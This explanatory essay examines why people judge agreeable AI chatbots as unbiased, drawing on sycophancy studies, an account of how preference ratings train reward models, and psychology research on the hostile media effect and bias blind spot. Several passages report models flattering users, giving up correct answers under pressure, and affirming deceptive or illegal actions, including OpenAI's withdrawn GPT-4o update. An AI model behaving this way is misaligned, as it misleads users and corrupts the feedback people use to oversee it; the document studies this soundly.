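# Why people judge agreeable AI systems as unbiased, and what that means for human feedback

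## What bias in an answer means and how ratings train AI systems

Perceived bias in AI systems is the degree to which people judge a chatbot, or one of its answers, to favour one side of a dispute. This judgement depends on both the answer and the person judging it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in experiments on political topics viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged their views as highly biased. Psychologists had described a similar habit in newspaper readers and television viewers decades earlier. With AI, the habit has a further consequence, because developers collect very large numbers of people's judgements of answers and train later versions of a model on them. Surveys, complaints and ratings from non-experts also serve as a public check on whether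 a model is fair.

Suppose Ruth wants stricter US gun laws and Carl opposes them. Both read a chatbot's answer to whether Congress should require a background check for every gun sale. Three paragraphs give reasons for the requirement, and a closing line mentions worries about cost and privacy. Every sentence is true. When a researcher asks whether the answer is biased, Ruth calls it fair and Carl calls it slanted.

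In everyday use, the word "bias" conflates several things that differ in this example. *Agreement* is whether an answer matches a particular reader's view, and this answer agrees with Ruth and disagrees with Carl. *Slant* is how far an answer favours one side, whoever reads it, and this one leans towards gun control. *Balance* is comparable treatment of the competing sides, which this answer lacks because it gives one side three paragraphs and the other one line. *Accuracy* is whether the statements are true, and here they are. *Perceived bias* is how slanted a given reader says the answer is, and Ruth and Carl judge this one differently. Carl is right about this answer. If the chatbot had given both sides equal space and care, Carl might still have called the result slanted, and then Ruth would have been right. Their judgements alone do not show which of them is right.

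A balanced answer can also be inaccurate. If a chatbot gave equal room to "yes" and "no" when asked whether human activity causes climate change, it would mislead the reader about the evidence. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call treating less credible views as equally valid "both-sidesism". Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, gives a starker example in *AI’s Political Architecture*. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person must decide.

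Now suppose the chatbot answers the climate question by saying that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. The answer is accurate, and in American politics it helps the side that wants to cut emissions. It therefore has a slant in the sense defined above, but no developer should want to remove that slant. Even a bare number can look partisan. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told only the current share. Some readers will take the figure as an endorsement of that share.

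Slant may not be entirely independent of the reader. Fisher and colleagues argue that strict political neutrality does not exist, because a moderate position is still a position and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Hall holds that contested political questions have no ground truth against which to call an answer unbiased. Both points are reasons to doubt that an answer can have zero slant, but they are weaker objections to comparing answers. One can still say that an answer with three paragraphs for gun control and one against leans further than an answer with two on each side.

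### Leaning without a false sentence

An answer can favour a side even when every statement in it is true. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) sort the ways this can happen into four types in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). Each type is easy to picture in the gun case.

- **Structural bias** ignores trade-offs and treats one position as the only defensible one, as if universal checks had no costs worth weighing.
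- **Framing bias** works through loaded contrasts or lopsided hedging. "Safety measures" meet "gun-lobby objections", or supporters "show" things that opponents merely "claim".
- **Selection bias** leaves out one side's facts or arguments. The answer counts shootings and never mentions people who used a gun to defend themselves.
- **Normative bias** passes a moral verdict that the evidence at hand does not support, for instance that no decent country would allow private sales without a check.

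*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a real example of selection, from a survey in which Hall and two colleagues had Americans rate chatbot answers. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it denies people a second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. Raters saw it as left-leaning.

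Fu and colleagues also measured how often such faults appear and how much they depend on the user. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, paired each with a short news-like event that had evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment. In some runs, the prompt included a label for the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Three AI judges then marked the faults in each reply by majority vote.

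| What the prompt revealed about the user | Replies with structural bias | Replies with selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group only | 30% | 20% |
| Stated opinion only | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

The event stayed the same throughout, so the rise comes from the information the model had about the person asking. AI judges measure this imperfectly. When people rated the political stance of 100 of the replies, their scores correlated moderately with the judges' (0.63), and the fault marks could be noisier still. The direction of the effect still matters for Ruth and Carl, because in real use they would often get different answers. Each would have told the chatbot something about themselves, and each might get an answer that leans their own way.

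The four categories are based on an earlier scheme in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which also holds that slant can arise "even when individual facts are correct". That scheme lists five kinds of bias: covering an issue one-sidedly, voicing political opinions as the model's own, declining political questions without good reason, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and amplifying it. Readers are likely to notice when their views are dismissed, but amplification is easier to miss because it sounds like being understood.

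### Sycophancy and its forms

Amplifying a user's stance is one case of *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or merits warrant. Researchers have used the word for different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of users' actions in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they frame a request for advice. A model may agree with a false claim from the start, or abandon a correct answer once the user objects.

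Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran published tests for all of these on a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions:

- *Agreeing with opinions.* On three sets of questions the model sided with the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.
- *Giving up correct answers.* After a simulated user had repeatedly pressed for a different answer, 60% of the model's final answers were right. The same model under an instruction to put accuracy before agreement finished at 82%. On questions without any pressure the two versions scored about the same, so the gap reflects yielding and not ignorance.
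- *Validating conduct.* The testers took 1,591 personal conflicts and told each from one party's side and then from the other's. In a quarter of them the model cleared both parties of blame.
- *Accepting the user's framing.* In half of its replies to personal questions and statements, the model took over the user's assumptions without questioning them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when those actions were deceptive or illegal.

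Agreement alone is not a sign of sycophancy, because the user may be right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic from genuine agreement using questions that have an answer key. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, provided the model answers 6 when a neutral prompt asks. If the user believes the answer is 6, the model's agreement is genuine. For questions without an answer key, such as those about gun control, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion; the reply shifts towards it; and the shift makes the reply's reasoning worse, for example by dropping a relevant alternative or a needed caveat. Under this test, warmth alone is not sycophancy, and neither is a change of mind in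 response to new evidence. Someone must still judge whether the reasoning got worse, and a judge who shares the user's opinion may not think it did.

Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94% of them considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, their ratings of the same behaviour differed widely. Test results also vary, with Gemini ranking as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual objections and the least sycophantic on one built around social advice. Research has concentrated on the forms that are easiest to score. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open capitulation on checkable facts, while 16 dealt with favouring a user's opinion through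 framing, hedging or omission, the form that a reader who shares the opinion is least able to notice.

### How a rating reaches a model

Human feedback is a leading suspected source of sycophancy. A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing, then trains it further on examples of good replies. In the rating stage that follows, annotators paid by the developer see a prompt with two candidate replies and pick the better one, usually with written guidelines on what "better" means. The developer stores the prompt, both replies and the choice. A large collection of these records is called *preference data*.

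Training requires far more judgements than people could supply, so developers build a second AI model, called a *reward model*, to stand in for the annotators. It takes in a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a single score. Developers train it on the preference data until the replies that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. It can then score replies that no human has seen. In the final stage, the chatbot writes replies to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software changes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

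An annotator's choice doesn't show the reason for it. One annotator may have picked a reply because it was clearer, another because it was more accurate, and a third because it was closer to the annotator's own politics, but the reward model receives the same kind of record from all three. Any feature that winning replies tend to share can therefore raise the score the reward model gives a reply.

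Ordinary users also rate replies, using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under them. An annotator compares alternative replies, often to a stranger's question, whereas a user rates a single reply in a conversation that the user began and that may concern the user's own opinions or behaviour.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Because the changes were released together, nobody can say how much the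 votes contributed. User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had tested the model on a small group of users, and their votes, side-by-side preferences and usage all seemed favourable. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response.

Expert opinion is consistent with this episode. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 89% of the researchers agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 75% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies. These are beliefs, mostly of academics who work on the problem, and the measurements behind them need to be examined separately.

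### Rating an answer as better and rating it as biased

People who rate which reply is better combine clarity, correctness, tone, length and everything else into one verdict, whereas people who rate bias judge a single property. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy topics with versions of their chatbot and rate separately whether it had considered several perspectives fairly, whether it had treated their own view with respect, whether they trusted it, and how satisfied they were. Participants were less satisfied with the version instructed to put accuracy first, and trusted it less, than the default. This lower approval does not show that they thought the version was biased, and Naveed and Fain add that they cannot tell whether the disagreement itself or its manner put people off.

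Preference ratings are used to train the reward model, while bias ratings are mostly used in surveys and audits. But judgements of bias can affect training even when no one asks for them, because an annotator who finds a reply slanted will tend to pick the other one.

Whether a guideline can correct a rater's preference for agreeable replies depends on the reason for that preference. Ruth might know that the gun answer leans her way and like it for that reason. If so, a developer could tell annotators to prefer balanced replies, and she could follow that guideline. But if she believes the answer is balanced, the guideline changes nothing, because she thinks she is already following it.

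Averaging over many raters does not obviously help either. Suppose people who think like Ruth give the gun answer 2 out of 10 for bias and people who think like Carl give it 8. A panel of seventy people like Ruth and thirty like Carl would give an average of 3.8. With the proportions reversed, the same answer would average 6.2. If raters' sense of what is neutral shifts with their own views, it is unclear how much of such a score reflects the answer's slant and how much reflects the distance between the answer and the raters' views.

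## Experiments with news: the hostile media effect

A researcher can separate the slant of a text from the views of the people judging it by showing the same text to opposing sides and comparing their ratings. Psychologists have done this with news since the 1980s, following an earlier experiment on how people read research. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one that seemed to confirm that the death penalty deters crime and one that seemed to refute it. Each group found the study that confirmed its own belief more convincing. Participants noticed obvious flaws in method, but they held these flaws against a study only when they disliked its result. Psychologists use the term *biased assimilation* for this tendency to accept agreeable evidence readily and look for faults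 in disagreeable evidence.

Participants also reported that the mixed evidence had moved them further towards the side they already favoured. Later research supports the biased reading of evidence more firmly than this polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues, and self-reported polarization on capital punishment. According to *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, people do actually shift from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently.

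### The Beirut broadcasts

Partisans often complain that the press is against them. This is surprising if they find support for their views in mixed evidence, because we might then expect them to watch mixed news coverage and think the reporter agreed with them. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) tested whether opposing sides would make this complaint about the same broadcasts.

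In September 1982, after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. American television covered the question of Israel's responsibility at length. Vallone and colleagues showed six news segments from three networks, 36 minutes in all, to 144 Stanford students. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. Most watched in small groups of mixed opinion and then filled in a questionnaire.

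| Students' judgements of the same 36 minutes | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

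Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. This tendency of opposing partisans to judge the same coverage as biased against their own side is called the *hostile media effect*. Each side also inferred that the editors personally held views opposite to its own.

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. In one, partisans agree about what a programme contains but judge it against different standards. A viewer who has spent years accepting favourable reports and finding fault with unfavourable ones will believe that most of the good evidence is on one side. To that viewer, a programme that gives both sides equal weight misrepresents the facts. Biased assimilation thus helps to produce these complaints, although it had seemed unable to explain them. Because of naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is, the viewer does not feel that they are applying a standard.

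In the other mechanism, partisans perceive or remember different content. The two groups watched the same tape, but their reports of favourable and unfavourable references differed widely. Vallone and colleagues relied most on the forecasts about neutral viewers. Partisans would presumably like to believe that neutral viewers will come to agree with them, yet each group expected the coverage to turn those viewers against its side.

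Vallone and colleagues tested whether different perceptions explained the whole gap between the groups' bias ratings by comparing the ratings again after adjusting for the content each student had reported. A large gap remained, so different standards seem to contribute as well. The experiment could not show whether partisans pay more attention to attacks on their side or remember them better.

In both partisan groups, students who rated themselves as better informed about the conflict saw more bias against their own side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41). Vallone and colleagues suggest that well-informed viewers can think of more things that a fair programme should have included. Self-rated knowledge correlated strongly with emotional involvement (0.74), so their effects are hard to separate, although knowledge predicted perceived bias better. If the same holds for AI answers, hiring raters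 who know and care about a topic would not remove the problem and might make it worse.

The effect does not appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% of them said that the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. The researchers then ran pilot studies in which supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rated specific articles about the campaign. The supporters showed no general tendency to see the articles as biased against their side, but by then the election was over and few of them felt strongly about either man. Vallone and colleagues chose the Beirut coverage partly because it aroused stronger loyalties.

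The effect also does not prove that the coverage was balanced. The neutral students' average rating of 3.8 was on the anti-Israel side of the midpoint, much closer to the pro-Israeli students' average than to the pro-Arab students'. Taken at face value, this means that the pro-Israeli students were right about the direction of the slant but exaggerated its size, while the pro-Arab students had the direction wrong. Vallone and colleagues advise against this reading. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it, and the better-informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between the two camps. Because the experiment had no independent measure of slant, it shows that the two sides cannot both be right, but not which is wrong or by how much.

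Later experiments used material that uninvolved readers accepted as fair. Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt showed an article on genetically modified food to several interest groups. According to the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, neutral readers called the article fair and balanced, researchers who supported biotechnology saw it as biased against genetically modified food, and members of a food cooperative that opposed such food saw it as biased in favour. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002) found the same pattern on both sides of the 1997 strike at the delivery company UPS.

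Gunther and Schmitt also presented the text to some readers as a student's essay instead of a news article. In *The Hostile Media Effect*, a meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, Krismer (2020) calculates that the gap between the two sides' ratings was 0.81 standard deviations for the article and 0.12 for the essay. Gunther and Schmitt attribute the difference to partisans' worry about a text's influence on other people, since a newspaper reaches many more people than an essay does. It isn't obvious whether a chatbot's answer is more like the article or the essay, because one person reads it, but that person may know that millions of others use the same system.

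### Coverage that favours the reader

A chatbot that agrees with its user presents slanted material to the person it favours. The Beirut study did not isolate this case, but researchers have since studied it as the *relative hostile media effect*, a term Krismer traces to Gunther and colleagues in 2001. Both sides agree on which way slanted coverage leans, but the side it favours sees less bias.

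*Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* (Feldman, 2011) reports three online experiments with opinionated news programmes. Audiences as a whole saw more bias in these programmes than in ordinary news. But people who agreed with the content saw less bias than people with no side in the issue, and much less than opponents did. Exaggeration by opponents could explain the gap between supporters and opponents, but not the gap between supporters and people with no side. However, the one comparison from Feldman's work in Krismer's meta-analysis shows almost no gap between the two sides (0.02 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error).

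Across 46 comparisons from 23 experimental studies, Krismer found an average gap of 0.67 standard deviations between opposing sides' ratings of the same material. If ratings follow a bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each side, each will rate the text as more hostile to their own side than the other person does about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The original Beirut result was the largest in the set, at 2.24. An earlier meta-analysis of 34 studies by Hansen and Kim (2011) found a correlation of 0.296, equivalent to a gap of about 0.6. Krismer criticises its statistical methods and its mixing of surveys with experiments, but reaches a similar figure.

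Krismer's average effect was 0.83 in studies where the two sides placed the bias in opposite directions and 0.35 in studies where they agreed on its direction. The second figure, which is modest, is the relevant one for agreeable content. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and it is partly a result of how Krismer sorted the studies, because two averages on opposite sides of a midpoint tend to lie further apart than two on the same side. The meta-analyses also had different results on involvement. Hansen and Kim found a stronger effect among people with more at stake in the issue, while Krismer, who measured involvement differently, found no reliable difference.

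Outside the laboratory, people choose their news, and the pattern changes. In *The Friendly Media Phenomenon*, Goldman and Mutz (2011) used national telephone surveys from 11 countries in the 1990s. Respondents named the newspaper and television news they used most, and said which party or candidate, if any, each one favoured. Goldman and Mutz compared these answers with how close respondents felt to the parties. In every country, at least as many readers saw their main newspaper as leaning towards their own views as saw it leaning away. Most television viewers saw no partisanship in their news. Where newspaper readership divided more sharply along party lines, people met fewer opposing views in their papers.

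These readers often recognised that their paper took their side, which suggests that people are not simply blind to agreeable slant. But the surveys could count only the favouritism that respondents noticed. If a reader mistook a friendly newspaper for a neutral one, the surveys recorded that the newspaper favoured nobody, so they cannot show how common that mistake was. Goldman and Mutz considered having coders measure each outlet's slant but rejected the idea, partly because coders' judgements may also depend on their politics. They knew of no earlier study in which coders from opposing political camps had agreed on which side a news source favoured.

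### The point that looks neutral

The hostile and relative effects need not have separate causes. Both would follow if people's own positions moved the point that they regard as neutral. As a simple illustration, suppose that

*perceived slant = s − k·r*

where *s* is the content's slant, *r* is the reader's position, and *k* is the pull of that position on the reader's judgement. Measure *s* and *r* on a scale from −10 (strongly against gun control) to +10 (strongly for it). A reader calls content fair when perceived slant is zero, which happens when *s = k·r*. If *k* is 0, the reader judges slant correctly. If *k* is 1, only content that matches the reader's own position looks fair.

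Put Ruth at +8 and Carl at −8, and let *k* be 0.25. Ruth's neutral point is then +2 and Carl's is −2.

| Slant of the answer | Ruth perceives | An uninvolved reader perceives | Carl perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 (fair) |
| 0 | −2 | 0 (fair) | +2 |
| +2 | 0 (fair) | +2 | +4 |
| +6 | +4 | +6 | +8 |

The balanced answer produces the hostile media effect, since Ruth thinks it leans against gun control and Carl thinks it leans towards it. The same happens with any answer between −2 and +2. At +6 both see a lean towards gun control, but Ruth sees less of it, which is the relative hostile media effect. Ruth is also like Goldman and Mutz's newspaper readers here, because they could tell that their paper was on their side.

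Ruth sees a mild lean of +2 as perfectly fair, but she would see the answer at +6 as fair only if *k* were 0.75. Rathje, Ye and colleagues report that participants viewed agreeing chatbots as unbiased. By the same arithmetic, either the pull on those participants was strong or the chatbots' slant seemed fairly mild to them even before that pull.

Applied to the Beirut ratings, the formula shows why the neutral students' average can't simply be taken as the coverage's true slant. Measured from the midpoint of 5, with positive numbers meaning a slant in Israel's favour, the average rating was −2.1 among pro-Israeli students, −1.2 among neutral students and +1.7 among pro-Arab students. If the neutral students had no position, the coverage had a slant of −1.2, and the partisans' own views raised the pro-Arab students' ratings by 2.9 points and lowered the pro-Israeli students' by only 0.9. If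 instead the two partisan groups' views shifted their ratings by an equal 1.9 points, the slant was −0.2, which is almost balanced, and the "neutral" students were pro-Israeli enough to lower their ratings by a full point. Both accounts fit the three averages exactly, so more ratings of the same kind would not decide between them. Researchers would need either an independent measure of the slant or a reason to believe that one group's views did not affect its ratings.

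The formula also applies to a panel of raters, whose average rating is *s* minus *k* times their average position. In the earlier panel of seventy people like Ruth and thirty like Carl, the average position is +3.2, so the panel as a whole will call an answer fair when it leans to +0.8. Adding more people in the same proportions makes that figure more stable but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

The formula simplifies how real readers behave. The pull may differ between groups and topics, and the failed pilot studies suggest that it can be close to zero when people do not care about the topic. The formula also does not show whether the pull is an error, because it can sometimes be rational to trust a source more when it agrees with what one already believes.

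### Hidden sources and paid answers

Readers react to an outlet's name as well as to an article's content, but the formula treats a rating as a response to content alone. In Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2020), 1,550 people used a specially built news site during the US presidential campaign, with articles from 11 outlets across the political spectrum. The site showed each article's source in a random half of the design. In the other half, it hid the source and removed the outlet's name from the text. Users rated articles from one to five stars for trust or quality.

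Partisans rated articles from politically sympathetic outlets 1.37 stars higher than articles from opposing ones when sources were shown, and 0.51 stars higher when sources were hidden. Because participants were randomly assigned to see the names or not, the difference of 0.86 stars, well over half of the total gap, can be attributed to the names. Almost all of it came from lower ratings for opposing outlets, which averaged 3.63 stars with their names hidden and 2.83 with them shown. Sympathetic outlets stayed at about 4.2. In an earlier round, in 2017, names had also raised the ratings of sympathetic outlets, by 0.26 stars among Democrats and 0.51 among Republicans.

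The gap that remained without outlet names is harder to interpret. It may reflect readers' politics, but the articles also differed in quality, and users chose which ones to open. In 2020 the gap came almost entirely from Democrats (0.67 stars, against 0.08 among Republicans). An annotator comparing two unlabelled AI replies is more like a reader who can't see outlet names than one who can, so we can't reliably estimate the size of the annotator's bias from the effect of outlet names on news ratings.

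Gallup/Knight Foundation also tested how well the average rating other NewsLens users gave an article predicted a given user's rating. The average of everyone else predicted well, with coefficients of 0.72 in 2017 and 0.54 in 2020. When the average included only people who did not share the user's party, the coefficient fell to −0.03 in 2017 and 0.19 in 2020. Much of the apparent agreement among users thus depended on including people from the user's own party.

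Other experiments differ on how much the source matters. Jakesch, Koren and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Source, Headline and Expressive Responding in Political News Evaluation*, randomly attributed headlines to Fox News or the New York Times and asked 400 Americans whether the headlines were true. The source had a comparatively weak effect, and readers' answers differed mostly according to whether the claim suited their politics. Kaufhold (2024) tested 1,332 people with Fox News and MSNBC, and found that partisans saw the other side's content as hostile but not the outlets. But Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, found that partisans saw bias in neutral coverage when it came from an outlet on the other side, even after accounting for their prior beliefs about the outlet and the content. The outcome may depend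 on the question. Readers can compare a headline's single claim with what they already believe, while a rating of trust or bias leaves more room for an outlet's reputation to matter. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, argue that partisans judge the other side's media by inaccurate stereotypes because they rarely use those media.

People may also give ratings that they do not believe. A partisan who calls an unwelcome report false may only be showing which side they are on, which researchers call *expressive responding*. Jakesch and colleagues tested for this by offering some participants a small payment for correct answers, and those participants' answers followed party lines less closely. The American Technion Society's *Partisan Headlines Win Trust* (2019) reports that right-leaning participants in particular accepted more left-leaning headlines as true when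 they were paid for correct answers. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports that a bonus of up to one dollar made judgements more accurate and less partisan among 462 US adults who judged 16 headlines, half of them true.

*Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reached the opposite conclusion with less familiar material. Its first study gave 350 American crowd workers 20 short summaries of politically charged research findings, half of them altered to contradict the real result, and offered some of the workers ten cents for each correct classification. Payment did not remove the partisan pattern. One way to reconcile the results is that money can make people report what they know, or think harder about it, but cannot give them knowledge they lack. People judging an unfamiliar claim may have little besides their politics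 to go on, so their partisan answer may be an honest guess.

The payment experiments all ask about truth, because an experimenter needs an answer key to decide who earns the bonus. Nobody has such a key for whether an article leans left, so the same method cannot show how many bias ratings are sincere. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, provides some indirect evidence by changing the task. The study's 102 readers saw less bias in a newspaper article when they judged specific aspects of it with the text in front of them than when they judged it as a whole without looking back. Readers who judged the whole article first also saw more bias in its parts. If the ratings were purely a show of loyalty, checking the text would probably not change them much. At least some of the perceived bias seems to come from a quick overall impression, which then affects the closer reading.

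## Experiments on self-judgement: the bias blind spot

If Ruth knew that her own views shift what looks neutral to her, she could take "looks fair to me" as a sign of a slight lean towards gun control and adjust her rating. People seldom make this correction. Most know that political loyalty distorts judgement, but the examples they can give tend to be of other people.

### Naive realism

Lee Ross, who had worked on the Beirut study, and Andrew Ward set out an explanation in 1996. They described naive realism as a chain of three beliefs:

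1. I see things as they are.
2. Other fair-minded people who have the same information will therefore see them as I do.
3. Anyone who does not must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

People come to see an agreeing source as unbiased when they move from the second belief to the third. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) point out that people infer bias, rather than observe it directly, when someone's account departs from what they take to be reality. Ruth can readily explain a chatbot's disagreement as bias, but when it agrees with her, she has no discrepancy to explain and so doesn't look for bias. She may also reverse the second belief and reason that since fair sources agree with her, a source that agrees with her is fair. That does not follow, because a sycophantic chatbot agrees for reasons unrelated to fairness.

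### The Stanford studies

Pronin and colleagues tested whether people exempt themselves from biases that they recognise in others. They asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they themselves and the average American showed each of eight biases, including biased assimilation and the hostile media effect. The descriptions used neutral words such as "tendency". On average the students gave themselves 5.3 and the average American 6.8, and the gap was significant for every bias. This tendency to see bias more readily in other people's judgement than in one's own is called the *bias blind spot*.

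Stanford students might really reason better than the average American, so in a second survey 30 students compared themselves with classmates in the same seminar. The gap fell from 1.4 points to 0.8 and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases, which did not include biased assimilation or the hostile media effect. A small difference can easily go undetected in a sample of 30, but the evidence on the two biases closest to judging an AI answer is weaker than the overall average suggests.

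The students did, however, rate themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). People notice these failings in themselves, but they usually get no sign that their judgement is biased. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport claimed to be less susceptible than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but not to the more noticeable ones.

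In the next experiment, people read about a bias just after showing it. Ninety-one students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves this way, and said how they thought the most objective measures available would rate them.

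| Response of the 79 students after reading about the bias | Share |
|---|---|
| Objective measures would rate me less favourably than I did | 24% |
| My ratings were accurate | 63% |
| Objective measures would rate me even more favourably | 13% |

Some of these students were presumably right to think themselves better than average, but if half of the 91 were, at most 46 of the 79 (58%) could be right. Yet 76% stood by their ratings or raised them. The students had just read that most people share the bias, which should have made it easy to admit.

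In the last experiment, pairs of strangers took a fake test of "social intelligence". The experimenter told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and told the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the one who had "succeeded" thought the test was more valid than the one who had "failed" did. All participants then read about the tendency to prefer tests on which one does well, and judged how much it had affected them and their partner. In those 15 pairs, participants thought the scores had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.3 on a seven-point scale) more than their own opinion (3.6). When the question simply named a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was smaller and not significant.

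Because the partner always had the opposite result, the experiment could not show how people judge someone who reaches the same self-serving conclusion as they do. That case is the closest human parallel to an agreeing chatbot. Pronin and colleagues report two findings that suggest people see their allies, like themselves, as less biased than others. The students in the first survey also rated one of their parents as less biased than the average American. In early results from a survey in Northern Ireland, Nationalists and Unionists each saw the other side as more susceptible to bias than their own. Neither finding isolates the effect of agreement, since people have other reasons to think well of their parents and their own community.

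### Looking inward for bias

Naive realism explains why people suspect those who disagree with them, but it does not fully explain why someone who has just read about a bias, and honestly looks for it in their own judgement, still believes they are free of it. Pronin (2007) attributes this to the weight people give to introspection. They search their thoughts for signs of bias, but bias mostly works outside awareness, so they find none and conclude that their judgement was sound. Psychologists call this misplaced trust in introspection the *introspection illusion*.

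People cannot examine anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by what they do. Suppose Ruth rates twenty chatbot answers on gun laws and nearly always gives the pro-control answers better marks. Carl sees the pattern and calls her biased. Ruth remembers thinking about clarity, evidence and tone, and does not remember wanting gun control to win. Her memory may be accurate, but she could still be biased, because her views could have affected which evidence seemed strong to her.

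Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this account in 2007. Their participants showed common biases, learned about them and then, as in the earlier studies, rated themselves as less susceptible than others. In explaining these ratings, they relied on their own thoughts to judge themselves but on visible behaviour to judge others. Pronin and Kugler then recorded participants saying whatever came into their heads as they considered whether bias had affected an earlier answer, and played the recordings to observers. Thinking aloud convinced the participants that they were probably unbiased, but hearing their thoughts did not convince the observers. The asymmetry therefore arises partly because people treat their own thoughts as better evidence than other people's, and not only because they lack access to other people's thoughts.

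Work on children fits this account. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* reports that children as young as seven expected more biased behaviour from others than from themselves, with little or no such gap for neutral behaviour. Children also begin to consider how thinking leads to decisions at about seven. The timing is suggestive, though many other abilities develop then too.

Introspection is also a poor guide to the influence of AI. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people made judgements alongside an accurate algorithm and a biased one. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. But the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

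### Do better reasoners have smaller blind spots?

If skilled reasoners saw their own biases more clearly, a developer could reduce the problem by choosing raters for ability. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) presents a scale that can be used to test whether they do. People read descriptions of 14 biases and rate, from 1 to 7, how susceptible they and the average American are to each. A person's score is the average difference between the two ratings. Scores from two tests eight days apart had a correlation of 0.80, so the blind spot differs consistently from one person to another.

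Among 661 US residents recruited online, the average score was 1.48 points. Scores were reliably above zero for 85% of them, by a lenient statistical standard, and only one person reliably rated themselves as more biased than the average American. Paid online workers are not a representative sample, and some of them may be less biased than most Americans. Scopelliti and colleagues compared the scores with other measures in parts of the sample to see whether high scorers were right about themselves.

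| Measure | Correlation with size of blind spot |
|---|---|
| SAT verbal score (US college admission test) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| SAT maths score | −0.13 |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | −0.23 |
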